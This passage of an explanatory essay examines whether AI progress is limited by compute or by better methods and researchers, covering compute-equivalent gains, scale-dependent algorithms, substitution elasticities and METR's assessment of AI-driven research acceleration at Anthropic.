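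Coding as a whole meets neither standard. Agents do many well-specified jobs faster and more cheaply than people, and for the factoring records they did specialised engineering that nobody else had got around to. But Ma and colleagues found that a fix can pass every test and still be wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents completed, unaided, fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff gave them. Good engineers finish most tasks of that length, so the compute OpenAI was willing to use had not yet been enough to reach the later milestones on Amodei's list.

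## How much progress came from better methods rather than more compute

A better model achieved more on Erdős's problems than a bigger budget did. But a model can be better because its developer used more training compute or found better methods. The argument's fifth premise, that methods and researchers are not scarcer than compute, depends partly on how much each has contributed to progress. If methods account for much of the progress, a forecast based on chips alone will get the dates wrong, even if good new methods keep arriving.

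By most estimates, better methods have contributed about as much to progress as growth in training compute has. The two contributions are hard to separate, though, because some of the most valuable methods work far better in large training runs than in small ones.

### Measuring methods in units of compute

Researchers often express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor of extra training compute that the old method would need to match it:

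compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method would need / compute the new method uses

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the same performance, so the efficiency gain from better methods is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.

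Effective compute is the compute a developer actually used multiplied by this gain. In the example, it is 10²⁶ FLOP, because the 2026 model performs as well as if the company had used that much compute with the old methods. Companies rarely train a model with the old methods to confirm this. Instead, they extend the old methods' scaling curve to estimate how much compute those methods would have needed, so the estimated gain is only as reliable as the curve.

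### What reasoning was worth

In 2025 Epoch AI used this measure to estimate how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The result was a factor of about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Early reasoning models also gained a factor of roughly ten on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and on a mock AIME.

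The extra training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably took less than 20% more compute. This one change of method therefore improved results on these tests about as much as 20 months of growth in training compute would, at the usual rate of fourfold a year.

Part of that gain comes from longer thinking, which makes every answer more expensive. Epoch AI made a similar comparison between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and again found a gain of about tenfold, with a range of 1 to 100 times. Reasoning training and longer thinking each contributed a factor of about 3, but longer thinking also multiplied the tokens per answer by 10 to 20.

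The estimates have other weaknesses. Epoch AI had few models to fit and had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Some test questions may also have leaked into the training data. One error probably makes the gain look too small. Pre-training methods improved from one GPT model to the next, but those improvements are counted as effects of compute, so the curve understates how much compute the old methods would have needed to catch up.

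The gain from reasoning also varies by subject. Models improved far more at mathematics than at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken, where they barely improved. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no benefit.

Reasoning was a new method, even though its success persuaded forecasters that compute was now the main limit. People who accept the argument can answer that this was the one idea the field still needed. They may be right, but a forecaster at the start of 2024 could have said the same about pre-training and would have missed the year's most important advance.

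### Faster progress since 2024

A single benchmark can't show whether progress sped up, because models soon answer nearly all of its questions correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this by estimating every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so even models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared.

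The Epoch Capabilities Index scores models on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026.

Two comparisons within the index suggest that the change of method mattered more than the size of the training run. DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1, and R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 with a modest amount of RL, scored 139.7, a gain of more than a year's progress at the old rate. GPT-4.5, which does not reason at length, scored 137.6 in February 2025, 5 points below o1, even though OpenAI probably used more compute to train it. But R1 and o1 used more test-time compute than V3 and GPT-4.5.

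Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates progress at about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it. The estimated date may be a few months too early, or something other than reasoning models may have sped up progress first.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked four measures for acceleration by fitting curves to earlier models and predicting the later ones. Progress sped up on the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. For these three, separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning gave the best predictions, and the reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only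 five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, so they suit an argument about reasoning models. But they don't isolate the effect of better methods, because developers increased both RL and test-time compute in the same months. The same problem affects a jump on Anthropic's version of the index in spring 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the jump was most likely a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run.

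### How fast methods improve

Reasoning was one of many improvements. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a faster decline in the training compute needed to reach the same ability, by a factor of about six each year.

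MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. It estimates that the compute needed to repeat what someone else has already done falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews the evidence and guesses that progress across all stages of training is about tenfold a year.

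| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) |
| Epoch AI, from the index | Mostly pre-training | 6 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10 times (2 to 50) |

If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and methods account for 44% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If methods improve tenfold, they account for 62%. The true share could lie well outside this range. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of how fast methods improve still differ by an order of magnitude.

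The rate of progress from better methods is hard to estimate, partly because companies seldom publish their training compute. Some companies also have better methods than others, which can look like progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as progress over time would imply a fivefold gain per month, or 244 million times per year. Epoch AI also cites researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the threefold estimate wrongly treats all laboratories as equally advanced at any one time. The true rate could be as much as nine times lower.

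### Better data as a method

A good part of the progress in these estimates may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that trained small models by combining each year's public model designs with each year's public text datasets, from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from better model designs.

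Multiplying the two gains gives 44, but the newest design on the newest data improved by only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. The test covered only ten fairly easy benchmarks and left out RL. The experimenters still think work on model design was important, mainly because it kept ever larger training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that a small-scale comparison can't measure.

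Progress from better data is mixed evidence for the argument from reasoning models. Models can write and filter training text, so some of this progress can come from compute. But the text collections in the experiment were mostly different selections from the same scrape of the web, and selecting from a fixed stock of text can improve it only so far.

### Methods that need scale

Changes in model design made a much bigger difference in larger training runs. Gundlach's group at MIT tried to explain a 22,000-fold gain in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Small models with all the tested improvements needed only about 8 times less compute than a pre-2017 baseline. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

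Their explanation is that the biggest improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with training compute. The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Suppose a model's avoidable error falls with compute C as a × C^(−α) for the old design and as b × C^(−β) for the new one. The compute-equivalent gain is then

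f(C) = (a / b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, C drops out, so the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute. For example, when α/β = 3/4, the gain grows tenfold each time compute grows 10,000-fold.

In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed a factor of 3.7, and all other changes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360 times. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured logarithmically.

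These numbers are uncertain, and the factor of 352 could easily be far off, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters and the results were extrapolated to training runs more than 10,000 times larger. The 2024 study also looked for such changes of slope in historical data and judged them negligible, but controlled experiments are better evidence that the effect exists, since historical models differ in too many ways at once.

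Reasoning training probably needs scale too. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that RL requires a base model that succeeds some of the time, and that small models stop improving at much lower levels. Nobody has measured how the gain from reasoning grows with training compute. But if GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was too weak to benefit, reasoning training could hardly have helped until after years of growth in pre-training.

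### Why the credit is hard to divide

When a method's value depends on compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. The efficiency of this series grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary transformers the same series shows no growth because it is always twice as efficient.

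Progress looks slower when compute is held fixed. Using figures from an earlier version of the same study, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months at the compute levels developers actually used, but would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the gain at that fixed level comes from the switch to transformers.

Davidson thinks the distortion is much smaller when AI companies compare new methods with those of a few months or a year earlier, as they probably do internally. In his example, the company could also have tried its 2026 methods with the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain at fixed compute is a factor of 2.5 instead of about 3.

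These numbers are invented too, but they show how the credit shifts. Effective compute grew tenfold in all, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and there are two ways to divide it:

| Order of counting | Credit to compute | Credit to methods | Methods' share on a log scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More compute first, then new methods | 3 times | 3.3 times | 52% |
| New methods first, then more compute | 4 times | 2.5 times | 40% |

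Either order is valid. The extra gain appears only when the company has both the new methods and the bigger budget, so it can't be credited to just one of them.

The gap widens over longer periods. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold in the decade or so that Gundlach and colleagues studied. The 3,360-fold gain from better methods at the end of that period would account for about a third of the total progress. The roughly 20-fold gain they estimate for a small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP would account for about a sixth.

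Scale-dependence therefore strengthens the claim that compute is *necessary*. A company with brilliant researchers and a fixed number of chips would have gained much less from the transformer than the industry did. Forethought adds that growing compute makes such methods easier to find. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version at current scale would have beaten an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly have missed it.

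The better methods were still needed. If the 352-fold estimate is right, a company still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed 352 times as much compute to get the same results. At fourfold growth a year, compute takes more than four years to increase that much.

### Gains from the set-up around a model

Developers can also improve results without any training, by changing the software through which a model works on a task. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, a result ARC Prize verified. With the standard set-up, it scored 70.3%.

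Training compute can't explain a 30-point gap between two runs of the same model, but test-time compute might. For example, a set-up that preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning could let it think longer about each move, or could save tokens because the model no longer has to work out the same rule twice. The set-up mattered, but the two scores alone don't show whether it raised performance without using more compute. A fair test would give both set-ups the same amount of test-time compute.

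The comparison is still relevant to what is scarce. Different software was enough for the model to master these environments, though someone who saw only the standard score might have concluded that it needed more training. Set-ups are also much cheaper to change than models, but one made for a single developer's models may help less with other models or other work.

### Ideas that scale may not supply

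A deeper objection is that giving AI some human abilities requires ideas nobody has had yet. People learn a new job from few examples (sample efficiency) and keep learning while they do it (continual learning). A language model needs far more data, and its parameters normally stay fixed after training.

In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data. He thinks developers have mostly given them broader and better data. The experiment with yearly text collections fits this view, at least for small models, because data improved results more than three times as much as model design did. If Patel is right, a model may seem to learn quickly because its developer has already trained it on something similar.

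*I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* replies that this gap measures "the wrong loop". Pre-training is very wasteful, and RL may take a thousand attempts to teach one skill, but a company pays for that only once. Suppose a skill takes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, generating those tokens costs $100, after which every copy of the model has the skill. A person who needs only ten attempts learns far more efficiently, but can't quickly pass the skill on to a million colleagues.

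Text can also stand in for some continual learning. A model can write down what it has found and reread it later, without changing its parameters. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked this way. With enough test-time compute, such notes can support long projects, although a model that has to reread its notes every time isn't learning as a person does.

In mathematics, the results of 2026 favour the reply. Models resolved dozens of well-known open problems although nobody is known to have solved continual learning, so the problems evidently didn't require it. An undisclosed new idea may well have contributed, but it didn't have to be human-like learning.

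ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of learning from little experience. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up. Models have therefore become much better at discovering unfamiliar rules within a task. Developers may have achieved this by training on many similar games, as Patel's account would predict, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that scale and better data can't help with such tasks at all.

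The objection remains stronger for long jobs that depend on local knowledge. An engineer who joins a company learns over months why its software has odd exceptions and which tests her colleagues distrust. AI developers cannot collect a thousand checkable attempts at most of those lessons, and many are not written down anywhere a model could read them. Lack of such knowledge may be one reason OpenAI's agents still fail at so many of the research tasks its staff give them, though weak planning or poor tools could also cause these failures. If it is a major reason, a method that let models learn on the job would speed up progress in coding more than another tenfold increase in training compute.

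## Whether AI research is limited by compute or by researchers

Researchers have to think of better methods, and they need compute to test them. Part of the fifth premise is that researchers are not scarcer than compute. If that is wrong, hiring researchers or building AI systems that can do their work will speed up progress more than new chips will.

Public evidence doesn't settle whether compute or researchers are scarcer. Laboratories' purchases up to 2024 are consistent with either answer. By late 2026, progress at Anthropic had probably about doubled in speed, mainly because AI was helping its researchers, but extra experiments may account for a good part of the gain.

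### How far labour can replace compute

Economists treat a laboratory's research output as a function, F(L, C), of its research labour L and its experiment compute C. If L grows tenfold and C stays the same, the change in output depends on what the extra researchers can do without extra compute.

Suppose every idea takes a fixed amount of compute to test and all the chips are already in use. Adding researchers then lengthens the queue of ideas to test but doesn't increase output. In this case, labour and compute are strict complements.

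Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a middle case, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

output = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Ten times the labour then multiplies output by 10^0.55, or about 3.5.

In the third case, researchers can easily replace compute. They might design experiments more carefully, drop weak ideas before testing them, or learn from a small run what others learn from a large one.

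The elasticity of substitution, σ, puts all these cases on one scale. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. Strict complements have an elasticity of 0, the middle case has 1, and easy substitutes have more than 1. For values other than 0 and 1, and with the same weights as above, the usual formula is

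F = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

If L and C both start at 1 and only L grows, output grows as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 2.58 (easy substitutes) | 5.1 | 41 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could not raise output above 2.22 times its starting level. But the elasticity hardly matters for small changes, since ten per cent more labour adds about 5% to output in every row except the first. A laboratory considering a few more hires can therefore ignore the differences between these rows, but they matter for a forecast in which AI supplies a hundred times as much labour.

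### What four laboratories bought

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity from how much more compute per employee a laboratory buys when chips become cheaper relative to wages.

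In the baseline model, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58. If the price of compute halved relative to wages, a laboratory would buy about six times as much compute per employee. In this model, labour can easily replace compute, so adding many AI researchers could speed up progress a great deal without new chips.

In their second model, Whitfill and Wu replace FLOP with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which they calculate by dividing experiment compute by training compute. They do this because a laboratory may have to test its ideas at close to frontier size to improve a frontier model, and frontier models keep growing. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and frontier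 experiments strict complements.

The two models disagree because they use different prices. The price per FLOP fell sharply relative to wages, but near-frontier experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than chip prices fell. In both cases, wages made up a shrinking share of spending. If the price per FLOP is the right measure, that shrinking share means laboratories readily replaced labour with compute, but if the price per experiment is, it means they had to keep paying for experiments because people could not replace them.

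Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices in another way. That is slightly on the complements' side of 1, which changes the answer to their question, although they call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar.

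Whether compute or researchers limit AI research depends mainly on whether researchers can trust small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of frontier size predicts what will happen at full size, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size run. The evidence from earlier sections is mixed. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a long RL run from its first half, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a small test would have underestimated the most valuable method of the period.

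### The feedback loop

The elasticity matters most if AI systems become able to do everything that researchers do. Whitfill and Wu describe progress with the equation

rate of improvement in methods = θ × A^φ × F(L, C)^λ

- A is the quality of current methods.
- θ is a constant that scales the whole equation.
- φ describes how past progress affects the search for new ideas. Above 1, each proportional improvement gets easier to find; below 1, harder.
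- λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work.

Better methods let each AI researcher run on less compute, so L grows with A even if the laboratory buys no chips. If the elasticity is above 1, research effort also grows, and the loop accelerates when φ + λ is more than 1. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed experiment compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. The loop could then accelerate only if φ alone were above 1. Whitfill and Wu think that implausible, because even a fixed team of human researchers would then have produced explosive progress.

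AI systems that do research run on chips, so some of what looks like labour is test-time compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli modelled whether AI could keep accelerating AI research with a fixed number of people and chips. He found that AI would have to improve in two ways at once. It would have to become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or the remaining tasks would be limited by the number of people. It would also have to do more work per unit of compute, because the same chips would have to cover more and more tasks.

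The loop keeps accelerating only if each doubling of total research effort more than doubles both AI's efficiency, meaning its output per unit of compute, and the most research the laboratory could produce with unlimited AI labour. The tasks that only people can do set that ceiling. In Tadepalli's main estimate, efficiency grows about 2.5 times a year and laboratory staff about 2.4 times. This gives efficiency a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, while the ceiling's return is well above it at 3.45. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%.

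Tadepalli points out that the 49% isn't a probability. The model also leaves out experiment compute. If near-frontier experiments are strict complements to labour, the loop could stall even where both of his conditions hold. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that experts disagree wildly about whether something like compute will block the loop.

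### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest look at a working AI laboratory so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

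METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. The old rate already covers most of the period since reasoning models appeared, so this acceleration is in addition to the one that Epoch AI dated to 2024.

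Other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

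METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other causes probably helped to start it in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So AI was mostly speeding up people, who still did the most important work.

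Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". As a result, METR could not publish the bottlenecks or the estimates of algorithmic progress, the two things an outsider would most like to know here. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

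Bot Mutiny mentions two more reasons for caution. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

Anthropic's incentives are unclear. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. Anthropic had publicly given a slightly lower figure than METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes its August statement that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of that report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it said was more likely too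 high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The two organisations therefore disagree more about the wording than about the size of the effect.

### Doubts about the acceleration

Some people doubt that progress accelerated much. In spring 2026, Anthropic released charts showing a striking jump on its own index for its model Mythos, but sceptics including the author and investor Ramez Naam questioned whether the jump was as large as it looked. Anthropic may optimise its models for the benchmarks in the index. Mythos also seems to have been larger than its predecessors. A larger training run alone would raise both the model's scores and the amount of code that staff produce with its help, so a rise in both doesn't show that the extra code sped up research.

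Mowshowitz grants that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Including the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also saw the training compute data and found that compute growth had not sped up, which is a good answer to the suggestion that bigger training runs fully explain the acceleration.

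The sceptics' stronger evidence is the figure of 1.4 for all developers. An index that covers many companies is harder for any one of them to tune to, and the combined figure ought to be higher if AI were doubling the pace of research throughout the industry. Still, 1.4 is an acceleration, and more than some well-informed people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

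### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

First, METR found no faster growth in training compute, so better methods have to supply the whole acceleration in effective compute. To double the total rate, they must improve more than twice as fast. If methods supply a share s of normal progress on a logarithmic scale, they have to speed up by a factor of

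1 + 1/s

The shares of 44% and 62% worked out earlier give 3.3 and 2.6, respectively. Cotra gets 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Second, labour is only one of the inputs that produce better methods. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labour. To find better methods 2 to 3 times as fast without extra compute, a laboratory would then need 4 to 9 times as much labour.

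The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of faster progress, the necessary speed-up is now about tenfold. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days of thinking, reading, talking and coding in one calendar day, not that each has nine new colleagues, who would get in each other's way. If the effect compounds as models improve, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

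The result is very sensitive to the first two steps. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, methods have to improve only 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast, which, when squared, means about 3 to 4 times the labour. The elasticity matters even more. With the weights in the table above and an elasticity of 2.58, a laboratory needs 3 to 5 times the labour to find methods 2 to 3 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, it needs 11 times the labour to find them twice as fast, and no amount of labour is enough to find them three times as fast. So if labour and compute are strong complements, labour alone can't explain what METR found. Either researchers can replace compute to a fair extent, or Anthropic also ran many more experiments.

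### How fast the researchers have become

There is little direct evidence for a tenfold speed-up, and self-reports are a poor guide. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's trouble judging how much AI helps them.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes an earlier claim of this sort. If the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be equally happy if AI disappeared and each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. Redwood Research thought that very unlikely. Writing code four times as fast falls far short of that gain if a researcher spends most of the day on other things.

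METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment that does not rely on self-reports. METR randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

The 1.8-fold speedup is well short of tenfold, but it compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had already made people three times as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them 5.4 times as fast. The task was also engineering with a clear measure of success, which is where AI helps most. AI may have sped up choosing what to research much less. On this evidence, Cotra's tenfold figure is possible but probably high.

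### Whether Anthropic also ran more experiments

Tadepalli answers Cotra's puzzle by saying that experiment compute grew too. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic may still have given its researchers more chips for testing ideas. He argues that the company had a strong reason to do so.

In his formula, the benefit of one more chip is proportional to (L/C)^0.55. If AI multiplies labour by ten and the number of chips stays the same, an extra chip adds about 3.5 times as much research as it did before. A laboratory that can buy chips at a constant price should keep adding them until it has ten times as many.

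When labour (L) and compute (C) grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in output on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. This gives 44 percentage points to AI and 36 to compute, and the remaining 20 are still due to other causes.

His assumption also lowers Cotra's estimate of the labour needed. If compute and labour grow by the same factor, output does too, so doubling or tripling the rate of new methods requires only doubling or tripling both.

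| | Cotra | Tadepalli |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment compute | Grew no faster than before | Grew in step with the gain in labour |
| Weight of labour and compute | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Cost of extra experiment compute | Plays no part | Constant |
| Labour needed to find methods 2 to 3 times as fast | 4 to 9 times as much | 2 to 3 times as much |

The assumption of a constant price is the weakest part of the reply. A laboratory can't order unlimited chips for next month, so it has to take some from training or from paying customers, and each further chip costs it more. Suppose every doubling of experiment compute makes the next chip 2.5 times as expensive. With a tenfold gain in labour, the laboratory would then only double its experiment compute, and AI would account for about 80% of the two inputs' combined effect.

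Tadepalli concedes that a constant price is probably unrealistic, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post. He answers a separate objection, that Anthropic may have been too slow to move compute to experiments, by saying that frontier laboratories surely reconsider their compute allocation every month. The summary also quotes one Anthropic researcher as "no longer bottlenecked on code", only on ideas and compute, and another who described trying ten ideas to see which worked. If those quotations are typical, easier coding shifted the bottleneck at Anthropic towards experiments, as Tadepalli predicts.

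Spending figures alone don't show whether compute or researchers limit AI research. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But its spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, and steady growth can't explain why progress sped up. For compute to explain it, experiments would have to have taken a rising share of the chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how compute is allocated, among other measurements. Allocation figures from before and after October 2025 would test Tadepalli's claim directly.

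Part of the dispute is about what counts as AI causing a gain in research output. Suppose labour and experiment compute both grew 2.5 times, so that output did too. Without the extra labour, output would have grown by a factor of 2.5^0.45, or about 1.5. Without the extra compute, it would have grown by a factor of 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7. If Anthropic bought the compute only because AI had produced so many ideas to test, METR can reasonably credit AI with the whole gain, even though a shortage of chips would have prevented much of it. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours regulations that restrict experiment compute, which would do little if labour alone had produced the acceleration.

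### Work that only people can do

More chips for experiments would not end a shortage of researchers if people still had to do part of the work. OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them without human help. METR found that people at Anthropic were still doing the most important parts of model training.

If a few kinds of work can only be done by people, researchers could remain scarce even after AI has taken over most of the rest. Suppose a project consists of 100 equally long tasks that a researcher has to do one after another. If agents did half of them instantly, the project would go twice as fast, but to make it ten times as fast, they would have to do 90. This isn't a strict limit, because real research isn't a fixed list of tasks, and cheap agents let people try things they would never have had time for.

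## How fast the supply of compute can grow

If compute determines when superhuman mathematics and coding arrive, the date depends on how much more compute they require and how fast developers can get it. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. That pace can last only a few more years unless spending on chips accelerates, because the world's total stock of AI chips has grown more slowly. How much more compute is needed and how fast methods will improve are both poorly known, and they affect the forecast date even more than the growth in supply does.

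### The largest training runs and the world's chips

In *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Its 2025 estimate of fourfold growth is still within that range. The new estimate relies mostly on data from older models because since early 2025 companies have disclosed little about how they train closed models.

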